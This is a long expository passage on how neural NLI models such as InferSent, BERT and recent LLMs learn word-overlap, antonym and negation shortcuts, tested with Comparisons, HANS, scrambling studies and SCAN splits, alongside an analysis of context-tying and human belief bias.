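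These figures do not explain why InferSent answered "entailment" and hardly ever "neutral", since 40.7% of the 1,000 most overlapping pairs are neutral. A better explanation comes from Gururangan and colleagues' finding that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, but only 0.2% of the others, contain no words that are missing from the premise. This is probably because workers often wrote a true caption by deleting words from the original. Because the three labels are equally common, about 96% of such hypotheses in SNLI are entailments. Every same-type hypothesis also uses only words from its premise, so "entailment" is a very good guess for a model that ignores word order.

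### Antonyms, and a table that needs correcting

Workers also wrote false captions by replacing a word with its opposite. For example, one caption describes a man in a white t-shirt taking a picture in the street, and the contradicting hypothesis is "A man is wearing a black t-shirt". To measure how common this was, Dasgupta and colleagues used WordNet, a database that lists words with their synonyms and antonyms. They looked up every synonym of each word in one sentence, then every antonym of those synonyms, and checked whether the other sentence contained any of them. This is a loose test, because the opposite of a synonym need not be the opposite of the word itself. They found antonyms in 12.2% of contradictions and 3.5% of entailments, and 61.2% of the pairs with antonyms were contradictions.

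The more-less pairs share nearly all their words, however, so Dasgupta and colleagues repeated the count on SNLI pairs with high overlap. In that group, 43.5% of contradictions contained antonyms, compared with 8.7% of entailments. But only 28.9% of the pairs with antonyms were contradictions, which they suggested was because contradictions are rare in the group. They describe the group as the 10,000 pairs with the most overlap, of which 24.8% are contradictions. On those numbers, antonyms would barely raise the chance of a contradiction, from 24.8% to 28.9%, and the heuristic would have little support among the pairs that most resemble the more-less sentences.

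The published figures cannot all describe those 10,000 pairs. Antonyms are five times as common in the group's contradictions as in its entailments (43.5% against 8.7%). By Bayes' rule, the ratio of contradictions to entailments must then be five times as high among pairs with antonyms as in the whole group. Among pairs with antonyms it is 0.84 (28.9 to 34.3), so in the whole group it must be about 0.17. The ratio is 0.63 (24.8 to 39.5) in the top 10,000 pairs and 0.17 (8.5 to 50.8) in the top 1,000, so the top 1,000 match almost exactly.

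The antonym figures thus appear to come from the 1,000 pairs with the most overlap. This correction is calculated from the published percentages, and Dasgupta and colleagues did not make it. If it is right, antonyms raise the chance of a contradiction from 8.5% to 28.9%, which supports the explanation that contradictions are rare among these pairs. The same arithmetic gives about 128 pairs with antonyms, of which 37 are contradictions, 44 entailments and 47 neutral.

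The correction strengthens the antonym cue, but even with antonyms present, "contradiction" is the least common label among the pairs that most resemble the more-less type. InferSent still gave that label almost every time. The network must have relied on the pattern in SNLI as a whole, where pairs with antonyms are usually labelled contradictions, or on something more specific than WordNet can detect, such as an otherwise unchanged sentence with one word replaced by its opposite.

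### Negation

Negation is another quick way to write a false caption. For a photo of men smiling at the camera, one worker wrote "The man is not smiling". Dasgupta and colleagues searched SNLI for "no", "not" and "n't", and found that 58.4% of the pairs with a negation were contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues independently found the same tendency with "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing".

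The cue is reliable but rare, as only 3.3% of contradictions and 1.1% of entailments contain a negation. In the high-overlap group, 60.0% of negated pairs are contradictions, although contradictions are less common there overall. This time the percentages do fit the top 10,000 pairs, but by Bayes' rule only about 50 of those pairs contain a negation. The high-overlap evidence for this heuristic therefore comes from a few dozen examples, and it concerns the type on which InferSent's answers were least uniform.

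### What the match between errors and data can prove

The SNLI counts show that the cues existed and that a learner could benefit from them. They also fit the direction of the errors on all three types. A network that had learned nothing about comparisons would not be expected to make such regular errors.

The counts cannot show that InferSent used these cues. Dasgupta and colleagues inferred each heuristic from the errors it was meant to explain, so only the SNLI figures are independent evidence. A different regularity that tends to accompany high overlap or antonyms would fit the evidence just as well. The heuristics also conflict on more-less pairs, where high overlap counts against "contradiction" and the antonyms count in favour of it, and the percentages don't determine which cue should prevail. The abstract in the conference proceedings describes InferSent's decision rules as "largely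 driven by" simple heuristics, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

Better evidence requires an intervention. Researchers can build test sentences that vary a single cue, as the later HANS test set did for word overlap, or change the training data and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Dasgupta and colleagues changed the training data.

### Retraining on comparisons

Dasgupta and colleagues divided Comparisons into about 40,000 pairs for training, 2,000 for validation (checking progress during training) and 2,000 for testing, with no pair in more than one set. In the first experiment they fine-tuned InferSent, continuing the training of the SNLI-trained network on comparisons alone. After 13 passes through the data, its accuracy on the test comparisons had risen from 45.36% to 99.8%, but its accuracy on SNLI had fallen from 84.84% to 56.37%.

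Dasgupta and colleagues attributed the loss on SNLI to the network overfitting to the comparisons. The lack of neutral pairs in the comparisons may also have contributed. Fine-tuning never rewarded the network for answering "neutral", and a network that never gives that answer cannot score above about 67% on SNLI.

In the second experiment they started again with an untrained network and mixed the training comparisons at random among the SNLI pairs. The comparisons made up about 7% of the mixture. After 12 passes the network scored 84.96% on SNLI, slightly above the original, and solved practically all of the test comparisons. The 2019 account gives the score on these comparisons as 99.55% in the text and 100.00% in the table. Dasgupta (2018) also reported 100.0% in a talk that July, *Evaluating compositionality in sentences embeddings*.

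From this, Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that the heuristics were a reasonable response to training data that rewarded shortcuts, and did not come from any inability of InferSent to represent or learn the rules. The experiment settles the question of representation. The same encoder, still using 4,096 numbers per sentence, can preserve who is more cheerful than whom without doing worse on captions.

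Whether the data are entirely to blame depends on what one expects of a learner. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have replied that nothing in the design makes the network systematic, and that it became systematic on comparisons only because someone supplied 40,000 training pairs. Those pairs illustrate a handful of patterns, and Dasgupta and colleagues left open how many pairs a network needs. The result also doesn't show that a different design would have learned the wrong heuristics from SNLI alone.

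Retraining also does not show that the network gave up its heuristics. We would expect the same unchanged SNLI score if it still relied on overlap and negation for captions and had learned a separate procedure for sentences with "more" or "less" and "than". Dasgupta and colleagues hoped that specially designed examples could guard against wrong heuristics more widely. In a later attempt with ordinary captions, crowd workers made small edits to SNLI premises or hypotheses so that the correct label changed, which should weaken cues that depend on the hypothesis alone. But training on those pairs did not yield better generalisation than training on unaugmented data (*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, 2020).

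No test pair occurred in training, so the network could not have reached its near-perfect score on comparisons by memorising the answers. But every noun and adjective in the test had appeared in the training data in other combinations, so the score did not show whether the network could apply the pattern to words it had never seen. Dasgupta and colleagues went on to test this.

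## Did retraining teach the same network an abstract rule?

In the rest of their 2019 study, Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether the retrained InferSent could apply the comparison patterns to words it had never seen and to words it had seen only in other kinds of sentence. *Cognitive Science* published the study in December 2020, but the figures below come from the 2019 version.

### Words the network had never encountered

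The researchers tested the network they had trained on both SNLI and the comparisons. They kept the three sentence patterns but replaced the two people being compared with one of three kinds of substitute. The simplest were real nouns that appeared in neither training set. The second were invented words, each represented by 300 random numbers in place of a real word's embedding. The third were long noun phrases such as "the grumpy man in front of us", whereas the training comparisons had used short ones such as "the man".

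Each of the three sentence types had 1,000 test pairs, and the scores are averages over the types. The last row of the table comes from a separate test in which adjectives replaced the nouns.

| What replaced the two people | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns absent from training | 47.9% | 82.0% |
| Random lists of numbers | 48.0% | 83.2% |
| Long noun phrases | 49.1% | 84.9% |
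| Adjectives from SNLI | 47.9% | 49.3% |

A model that ignores word order cannot score above 50% on these pairs, so the retrained network must have used word order even with words it had never encountered. The random lists show most clearly that what it learned was not tied to particular words. They carry no information about meaning, or even about being nouns, yet the network handled them as well as real nouns.

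The scores were still 15 to 18 points below the near-perfect result on familiar words, and Dasgupta and colleagues called the network's representation "partially abstract". The average also doesn't show how the errors were spread across the three sentence types. An average of 82% could come from 82% on each type, or from perfect scores on two and 46% on the third.

The study introduced the test with an invented adjective, "boffy". Anyone can infer from "Anne is more boffy than Bob" that Bob is less boffy than Anne. But the adjectives in the test sentences came from SNLI, as before, and only the people were new. The results therefore show that the network could generalise to new people, but not whether it could generalise to new adjectives.

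A network could also pass without representing what a comparison means. In a "same" pair, the entailed hypothesis repeats the premise word for word, so the two sentence embeddings are identical and every difference the classifier receives is zero, whatever the words are. In "more-less" and "not" pairs, only the entailed hypothesis swaps the two people. A network can therefore solve all three types by checking whether the people changed places and whether "more" became "less" or gained a "not". The answer is entailment if both changes happened or neither did.

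That procedure is correct for these sentences, and one could call it the rule in another form. It would go wrong if the second sentence changed the adjective, for example from "more cheerful" to "more tired", because the right answer would then be neutral. The tests with new words contained no such pairs.

### Adjectives in place of nouns

Dasgupta and colleagues also tested whether the rule was too general. They filled the noun positions with random adjectives from SNLI, which were in the network's vocabulary but had never appeared in those positions in its training. One resulting pair was "the punctual is more cheerful than the man" and "the punctual is not more cheerful than the man". The first is not a proper English sentence, and they thought the pair had no clear right answer. The retrained network scored 49.3%, hardly better than before retraining.

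The researchers regarded this failure as human-like. They argued that people apply a rule within categories such as nouns, not to every word, and that a learner can work out a word's category from the words that usually surround it. This explanation also fits the random lists. A person who hears an invented word after "the" will take it for a noun, because they know nothing about it that suggests otherwise.

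But the researchers did not ask people to judge the ungrammatical sentences. They scored the network's answers against the labels that the rule would give, so the 49.3% score shows that the network did not follow the rule, but not that it recognised the sentences as odd. A simpler possible cause is that the network had trouble with any known word in an unfamiliar position, grammatical or not. Separating the two explanations requires testing words that are new to a position but grammatical there.

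### The context-tying experiment

Dasgupta and colleagues ran such an experiment with two of their three kinds of sentence pair, same and more-less.

They generated 920 long noun phrases by a single procedure and divided them at random into two groups of 460, here called A and B. Nothing distinguished the groups except how the researchers used them in training. They then fine-tuned the SNLI-trained InferSent in three different ways, each time with 5,000 pairs of each kind:

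- In the control regime, all 10,000 pairs used group A phrases, so the network never encountered group B.
- In the second regime, half of the more-less pairs used group B phrases. All the same pairs used group A.
- In the third regime, half of the same pairs used group B phrases. All the more-less pairs used group A.

All three networks therefore trained on both kinds of sentence equally often, and group A appeared in both kinds for every network. The researchers tested each network on pairs that were not in any training set.

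| Group B phrases in training | Group A, both kinds | Group B, more-less pairs | Group B, same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.44% | 95.72% | 95.78% |
| In more-less pairs only | 97.02% | 99.7% | 67.71% |
| In same pairs only | 98.0% | 61.16% | 99.96% |

The control network scored about 96% on phrases it had never encountered. The other two networks did almost perfectly on group B in the kind of sentence where they had practised it, but much worse in the other kind, where their error rates were 32% and 39%, compared with about 4% for the control network. For example, if group B included "the grumpy man in front of us", a network that had practised the phrase in more-less pairs would do worse on it in a same pair than a network that had never encountered it. Dasgupta and colleagues named this failure context-tying.

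The control scores are higher than the 84.9% for long noun phrases in the earlier test, but the two are not comparable because the control network had trained on 460 other long phrases, faced two sentence types instead of three, and had no SNLI pairs mixed into its fine-tuning.

### Why the result is odd for a rule and natural for a statistical learner

A rule with variables applies to a phrase regardless of the learner's past experience with it. If a learner knows how to compare any X with any Z, practice with a particular X may help or make no difference, but it should not do harm. Here, training on 2,500 extra, correctly labelled examples of group B phrases lowered the network's score by about 28 points on one kind of sentence and 35 on the other.

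The result is much less surprising for a learner that adjusts connection strengths to reduce its errors. When the two people swap places, a same pair is a contradiction and a more-less pair is an entailment, so the network has to distinguish the two kinds of pair to answer correctly. The reliable cue is whether "more" turned into "less". But in the second regime, a group B phrase was an equally good cue whenever it appeared, because it occurred only in more-less pairs, and training did not penalise the network for relying on it. Group A phrases occurred in both kinds of pair, so relying on them would have caused errors that training corrected. An unfamiliar phrase has no such associations, so the network has only its general procedure to use.

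A network that relied only on the phrase would have applied the wrong pattern to every test pair and scored zero. The actual scores would fit a network that did this on roughly 30% to 35% of the pairs and otherwise performed like the control, or one that guessed between entailment and contradiction on about 60% to 75% of them. The accuracies alone are not enough to tell these possibilities apart, but in both the network still has the general procedure, and what it learned about the phrase in training interferes with it.

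The argument used to defend the failure on SCAN's "jump" is weaker here. It holds that a learner could reasonably assume the word never combines with "twice". A learner might likewise infer that certain phrases never occur in same pairs, but that is no reason to think that a sentence containing one of them contradicts an exact copy of itself. The control condition also shows that narrow experience can be worse than none, which the SCAN experiments did not show.

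It also weakens the human-like reading of the adjective test. Every group B phrase was grammatical in both kinds of sentence, yet the network still had trouble with the kind it hadn't practised. It may have failed with the adjectives for the same reason, rather than because it had learned what a noun is.

### The comparison with human belief bias

Dasgupta and colleagues compared context-tying with belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives an example whose premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. Many people accept the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout changes the conclusion to "some cigarettes are not addictive", which people usually reject.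 The two arguments have the same invalid form.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, found substantial belief bias in three experiments, especially on invalid arguments. They found equally substantial effects of logic, so both belief and logic influenced their participants.

People encounter "broccoli is more nutritious than candy" more often than its reverse, because only the first is true. Yet "candy is more nutritious than broccoli" still entails that broccoli is less nutritious than candy. On the researchers' account, the statistics of what people have read and heard can interfere with this inference, just as the network's training history interfered with its rule.

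In *Précis for Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, a summary of her doctoral thesis, Dasgupta proposes a common cause for belief bias and context-tying. A mind with limited time saves effort by reusing the results of earlier inferences, which makes it good at frequent questions and worse at rare ones. She argues that neural networks do something similar when they learn one function from many examples. On this view, both effects are drawbacks of adapting to an environment.

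However, the experiment is quite different from the broccoli example. Belief bias concerns what people think is true, but the training pairs contained no information about which people really are more cheerful. They varied only the kind of sentence in which a phrase occurred. A closer test would train a network often on one comparison and rarely on its reverse, then test what it infers from the reverse.

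Dasgupta and colleagues noted a limit to the parallel. They wrote that belief bias appears mostly in children and in adults who are under time pressure or have other demands on their attention. Adults can slow down and reason abstractly, but the network cannot. The researchers explained this with a popular theory that people have a fast, heuristic way of thinking and a slower, deliberate one.

People overcome the bias less reliably than this suggests. *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* reports a pencil-and-paper task in which participants also had to explain their answers. In one argument, the premises were that all flowers fade and all roses fade, and the conclusion was that all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. Only 4% of 50 untrained participants judged the argument correctly, compared with 10% of 80 trained participants.

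The two-process theory is also disputed. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* argues that it is premature to call the question settled because single-process explanations remain available. Among the theories of belief bias in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, selective scrutiny contrasts most clearly with InferSent. It holds that people accept believable conclusions uncritically and reason carefully only about unbelievable ones. InferSent has no such second stage and runs the same computation on every pair, unusual or not.

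The contrast between people and the network is clearer on easy inferences, because belief bias is most evident when the logic is difficult. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, a later study, tested people on simple natural language inference as well as on harder problems. It detected no significant effect of content on their accuracy on the simple task, even when the sentences were nonsense. Inferring that Bob is less cheerful than Anne is about as simple, so the network's 61% and 68% probably have no close equivalent in adults.

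### Will adding training examples scale?

Because the network tied words to the contexts where it had encountered them, Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that adding examples to correct bad heuristics would not scale to language as a whole. Language has infinitely many sentences, and most words occur in only a small fraction of the contexts that grammar allows. Training data for such a network would have to show every word in every context, which would take a combinatorially large number of examples. They suggested building useful assumptions into networks from the start, since human infants do not begin as blank slates either.

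The premise about word use is plausible. Most of the distinct words in a large body of text are rare, so many must appear in only a few constructions. The experiment also suggests that a network can tie a phrase to its context after little exposure. If each of the 2,500 pairs with group B phrases contained two such phrases, each phrase occurred in only about 11 pairs.

But the experiment tested an extreme case, in which a phrase occurred in one kind of sentence and never in the other. In ordinary text, a common noun such as "man" occurs in nearly every construction, but more often in some than in others. The study did not test this kind of uneven but overlapping use, so its results don't show how many examples in the missing context would have repaired the damage. In SCAN, adding a few dozen "jump" commands had repaired most of it.

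Whether the word "combinatorially" is apt also depends on what counts as a context. If a context is a kind of sentence, the number of cases to cover is the number of phrases multiplied by the number of kinds. That gives 1,840 cases for the experiment (920 × 2), and 20,000 nouns in 100 constructions would make two million. That is a lot of data, but the total grows only in proportion to the vocabulary. It would grow combinatorially if the network tied each phrase to the particular words around it, but the retrained network's near-perfect scores on new combinations of familiar words are evidence against that.

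The argument is stronger if constructions themselves combine. A comparison can be nested inside a condition, which can be nested inside a report of what someone said. Ten constructions nested three levels deep give 1,000 arrangements, and each further level multiplies the number by ten. If a network treated every arrangement as a separate context, no data set could cover them all. Whether InferSent would do so is unknown, because the experiment used only two kinds of sentence and no nesting.

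## Did other tests of sentence inference find the same shortcuts?

Other researchers tested more network designs on passives, conditionals and plain subject-verb-object sentences. Most of these networks wrongly answered "entailment" when two sentences shared their words, as InferSent had on "same" pairs of comparisons.

### HANS and its three heuristics

Dasgupta and colleagues inferred their heuristics from InferSent's errors. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) instead started with three heuristics that a network might learn, then wrote sentence pairs on which each one gives the wrong answer. They called the test set HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems (NLI is natural language inference).

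Their networks learned from MNLI, a collection of 392,702 training pairs that crowd workers wrote from many kinds of text. The last two columns of the table show how many MNLI pairs support and contradict each heuristic. Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so each count includes the ones below it.

| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Example where this is wrong | For | Against |
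|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

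A learner that adopts these heuristics is therefore right eight to eighteen times as often as it is wrong. Many of the exceptions are also weak evidence against the heuristics. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a network could keep the heuristic and add a separate one for negation.

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from 30 templates. For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs it gets right and five produce pairs it gets wrong. McCoy and colleagues used only plausible sentences, and only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the test required. They scored answers as "entailment" or "not entailment", so a network that always answered "entailment" would get 50%.

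They tested four networks. The decomposable attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads sentences in order with LSTMs, and SPINN combines words according to a grammatical analysis. BERT is a transformer that learned from a very large body of text before it was trained on MNLI. All four did well on ordinary MNLI pairs and scored at least 93% on the HANS pairs that fit the heuristics. On the pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer, BERT scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. The other three networks scored at most 11% for each heuristic.

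BERT misjudged every pair in which the subject and object swap places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Fodor and Pylyshyn used sentences of this kind to illustrate systematicity. Yet other research had found that BERT matches verbs to their subjects well, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had this information but had not learned from MNLI how it bears on inference.

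Crowd workers also found HANS difficult. The 95 whose answers the researchers kept averaged 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and on the other pairs (77%), so their mistakes probably did not come from these heuristics.

### How much do the standard tests need word order?

A network may not learn word order if it rarely needs it to get its training examples right. In *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) replaced the recurrent layers of three strong networks with layers that ignore word order. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI fell by only 1.5 to 7 points, and one of the altered networks reached 85.0% on SNLI, about the same as InferSent. Two networks trained on sentences with shuffled words lost only 1 to 4 points on normal sentences.

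The same researchers also tested seven networks on pairs whose correct label depends on word order. In 971 pairs, they swapped the subject and object of an SNLI caption. People labelled 84% of a sample as contradictions, but no network gave that label to more than 5.5% of the pairs. In another 1,783 pairs, an adjective describes one noun in the premise and a different noun in the hypothesis, which usually makes the pair neutral. Six networks labelled at most 9% of these pairs neutral, and the seventh, DIIN, labelled 45% neutral.

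Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, scrambled the test sentences instead, making 100 random reorderings of each pair with no word left in its original place. RoBERTa, a transformer, gave the correct label to at least one reordering for 98.7% of MNLI pairs, compared with 90.6% accuracy on the normal sentences.

That headline figure is weak evidence, because a network guessing at random would almost certainly pick the right label at least once in 100 attempts. When RoBERTa labelled a pair correctly in normal order, it gave the same label to 71% of the reorderings on average, which is more informative. InferSent, trained on MNLI, did so for 84%, so it was more like a bag-of-words model than RoBERTa was.

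Two human experts labelled 200 scrambled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. The comparison with RoBERTa is uneven, because the researchers had picked only scrambled pairs that RoBERTa got right. Still, the experts' difficulty suggests that RoBERTa was using something other than the meaning a human reader would reconstruct from the sentences.

Accepting scrambled sentences is a different failing from the one HANS exposes. A network might use word order correctly in normal sentences and still guess sensibly from the words when the order is useless. Sinha and colleagues also found the behaviour easy to remove. They retrained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs, and the share of pairs with at least one accepted reordering fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal MNLI pairs. One would expect about a third if the network now gave every scrambled pair the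 same label.

### Is the gap in the data or in the network?

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell whether a low score on a test like HANS comes from the network or from its training data. The researcher trains the network further on a few examples from the difficult test, then measures its accuracy on both the original test and new difficult examples. If it does well on both, the original training data had a gap. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the network. If the score on the original test drops, the two data sets conflict in some way, perhaps because their labels have different frequencies.

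They applied the method to ESIM and DA, using altered MNLI pairs from an earlier study. One set added "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which reduces word overlap without changing the right label. Another added "and false is not true", which introduces a negation. With 100 extra examples, less than 0.03% of MNLI's size, ESIM recovered over 90% of its lost accuracy on both sets. Extra examples barely helped either network with misspelled words.

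McCoy and colleagues ran a similar experiment with far more new training pairs. They added 30,000, built from the HANS templates, to the MNLI training set and trained each network again. The table shows accuracy before and after. Its three right-hand columns cover only the pairs on which the heuristics give the wrong answer.

| Network | Ordinary MNLI test | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
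|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72.4% → 66.0% | 1% → 26% | 2% → 74% | 3% → 100% |
| ESIM | 77.3% → 77.6% | 1% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| SPINN | 67.0% → 63.9% | 2% → 90% | 6% → 100% | 11% → 100% |
| BERT | 84.1% → 84.4% | 16% → 100% | 4% → 100% | 16% → 100% |

By Liu and colleagues' criteria, the failures of ESIM and BERT came from the data, and DA's remaining failure came from its design. The DA result is a useful check on the method, because DA does not represent word order and so could not have learned to recognise a swapped subject and object. It could learn the constituent cases because those depend on single words such as "unless" and "probably".

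By the same criteria, the Comparisons experiments support two different conclusions about InferSent. Fine-tuning on comparisons alone ruined its SNLI score, which would indicate conflicting data sets, but training on the mixture did not, which would indicate a gap in the data. The second conclusion is more trustworthy because Liu and colleagues warn that their method misleads when the extra examples have lopsided labels, and the comparisons included no neutral pairs. Liu and colleagues also stopped training once accuracy on the original task no longer improved, which guards against the kind of forgetting that InferSent showed.

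The number of extra training examples also matters. A network that recovers after 100 examples probably had most of the ability already. InferSent received about 40,000 training comparisons and BERT received 30,000 HANS-like pairs, so those results show that the networks could learn the distinctions, but not that they were already close to making them.

Closing the gap also does not show that the network learned a general rule. In Liu and colleagues' study, ESIM recovered on a test of numerical reasoning after training on 100 examples or fewer, though its MNLI accuracy fell. It probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules solve over 80% of the test, partly because hypotheses with "more than" or "less than" are nearly always neutral.

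Nie and colleagues also found that training on one kind of sentence pair did little for another. After training on pairs with swapped subjects and objects, ESIM got 99.1% of such pairs right, but its accuracy on pairs with moved adjectives rose only from 4.8% to 6.5%. It also wrongly answered "contradiction" almost three times as often on the adjective pairs.

McCoy and colleagues checked for the same problem by leaving some templates out of the extra training data. BERT got every example with a swapped subject and object right, although its extra training had included none, but it failed on passive sentences. Some passives in HANS entail the hypothesis ("The authors were supported by the tourists", so "The tourists supported the authors") and others do not. When the extra data contained only passives that did not entail the hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on those that did. It also scored 0%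 in the reverse case. It had apparently tied passive premises to whichever label came with them in training, much as InferSent tied phrases to one kind of comparison.

The researchers also tested BERT on comparisons from Dasgupta and colleagues' data, which resemble none of the HANS templates. Training with the HANS-like examples raised its accuracy on short pairs that are not entailments from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

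Whether the data or the network causes the shortcuts is too simple a question, because how far a fix generalises depends on both.

### Newer models on HANS

Networks trained the original way still show the original failure. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with standard training scored about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three kinds of misleading pair. The best method there that kept accuracy on entailments changed how BERT was trained and raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%. Small language models do little better. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the unmodified Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion connections, scored 52.3% on the whole of HANS.

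Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and follow written instructions without special training on inference, have done much better. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, found that GPT-4 got 100%, 73.5% and 80% right on the three sets of misleading pairs. It also got about 96% of the entailments right, so it did not do well on the misleading pairs just by avoiding the answer "entailment". Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, report 82% on the whole test for GPT-4o and 52% for a BERT they trained on MNLI. GPT-4o scored above the crowd workers' average and well below the linguists'. Much stronger models have since overtaken it, so its score is a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

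The examples in a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy. Yuan and colleagues put three MNLI pairs into the instructions, and the accuracy of LLaMA2-Chat-70B on misleading pairs fell from between 35% and 54% to below 4%. GPT-3.5 also got much worse, while GPT-4 hardly changed on two kinds and improved on the third. Three pairs are too few to teach a statistical pattern, so they probably brought out a tendency the models already had. In contrast, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that even one example from the test's own data made newer Llama and Mistral models much more accurate. They found little or no HANS text in the training data they checked, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the improvement.

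People may make some of the remaining errors too. HANS includes sentences that are easy to misread, such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which a reader may at first take to mean that the managers heard the secretary. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested people and models on other sentences with this structure. People got 30% right, GPT-5 45% and OpenAI's o3 56%.

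Models can also still struggle with comparisons. In *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025), they often wrongly accepted certain conclusions, possibly because the premise and conclusion shared so many words.

### Damaged sentences in 2026

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) repeated the scrambling tests with recent language models and deleted whole classes of words, such as all nouns. They compared MNLI with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose writers tried to fool strong models. Without nouns, the seven of eight models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Shuffling the words produced a similar contrast in the models with public weights.

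The models might have memorised MNLI, which has been online for years. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 316 new sentence pairs based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Some pairs imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its known cues, such as a negation in a contradicting hypothesis. Removing nouns hurt all eight models less on the MNLI-style pairs, though none could have seen them before. When only nouns and verbs remained, so that words like "not" were gone, the seven models tested did better on the pairs without cues. Shortcuts in the data explain both results better than memorisation does.

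The same models labelled 93% to 98% of the cue-free pairs correctly when the sentences were intact. They could therefore draw these inferences without the usual cues, even though much of MNLI does not require them to. The pairs were fairly easy, and in most cases a single volunteer had checked the label.

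## Does a high score on SCAN show that a network has learned rules?

The habits of crowd workers gave networks shortcuts on SNLI and MNLI. SCAN has no such habits, because a short grammar generates every command and answer. A network could still score well without learning that grammar, and from 2018 onwards several groups, some including Lake or Baroni, looked for signs of this.

### Holding out a combination instead of a word

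The jump split requires the network to work out from one isolated command what kind of word "jump" is, and then combine the word with modifiers. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) conceded in *Rearranging the Familiar* that the failure on this split was arguably less a failure of compositionality than a failure to learn a useful embedding for a new word quickly. They therefore designed splits in which the network had practised every test word in many commands and only the combination was new.

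In SCAN, "left" and "right" work the same way except for direction. Both modify a verb, and "around" and "opposite" modify both of them. A learner that has seen "jump left", "jump right" and "jump around left" can work out "jump around right" if it has noticed this symmetry.

Loula and colleagues trained the LSTM that Lake and Baroni had found best overall. The table shows its average accuracy over five runs. "Primitive" stands for any of the four action verbs.

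| Phrase missing from training | Related training commands | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "jump around left", "walk around right" | 1,173 | 98.43% |
| Primitive right | "jump left", "walk around right" | 4,476 | 23.49% |
| Primitive opposite right | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 4,476 | 47.62% |
| Primitive around right | "jump around left", "walk right" | 4,476 | 2.46% |

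The score of 98.43% shows that the network could put "jump" into a frame that it had seen with "walk", "run" and "look". The last row shows that it could not build the frame from its parts when it had seen no verb in that frame, so the high score does not show mastery of "around" and "right".

The individual errors also suggest that the network had not learned a rule for "around". In the "Primitive around right" split, it correctly carried out "jump right after walk around right", but when given "walk around right" alone, it replaced one of the four right turns with a left turn. A rule that worked inside the longer command would also work on the shorter one.

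Length does not explain all the failures either. In the "Primitive right" split, the network had to produce answers such as RTURN RUN for "run right", which were shorter than many it had practised, and it still failed on about three quarters of the commands. Length may have played some part elsewhere, since the network did much better with "opposite right", which needs two turns, than with "around right", which needs four turns with the verb repeated after each. The "opposite right" score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 18 points.

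The training data were more ambiguous than the table suggests. Loula and colleagues removed the matching "turn" phrase, such as "turn around right", from the training and test sets because doing so consistently raised accuracy. In the last split, "around" therefore occurred only with "left". Those commands fit the rule that "around" repeats whatever turn the next word names, but also a rule that "around" itself means four left turns. The symmetry of "left" and "right" elsewhere in SCAN is evidence for the first rule but doesn't exclude the second. In the "Primitive right" split, the size of the test set matches the grammar only if the researchers also removed "turn right", so the network never saw "right" without "opposite" or "around" before it.

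### One verb is enough, but one command is not

Loula and colleagues then varied how many verbs the network saw with "around right", and always tested it on "jump around right". The network failed when it had seen no verbs with the phrase but was almost perfect after seeing it with "look" alone, and adding "walk" and "run" made little difference. Once the network had learned the phrase with one verb, it extended the phrase to the others by analogy.

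Including one verb, however, added about 1,100 commands to the training set, because "look around right" can be combined with many other phrases. When Loula and colleagues added these commands a few at a time, accuracy rose gradually, reaching about 70% with 64 commands and peaking with 512, nearly half of those available. They concluded that the network was accumulating evidence for specific cases instead of working out a general rule.

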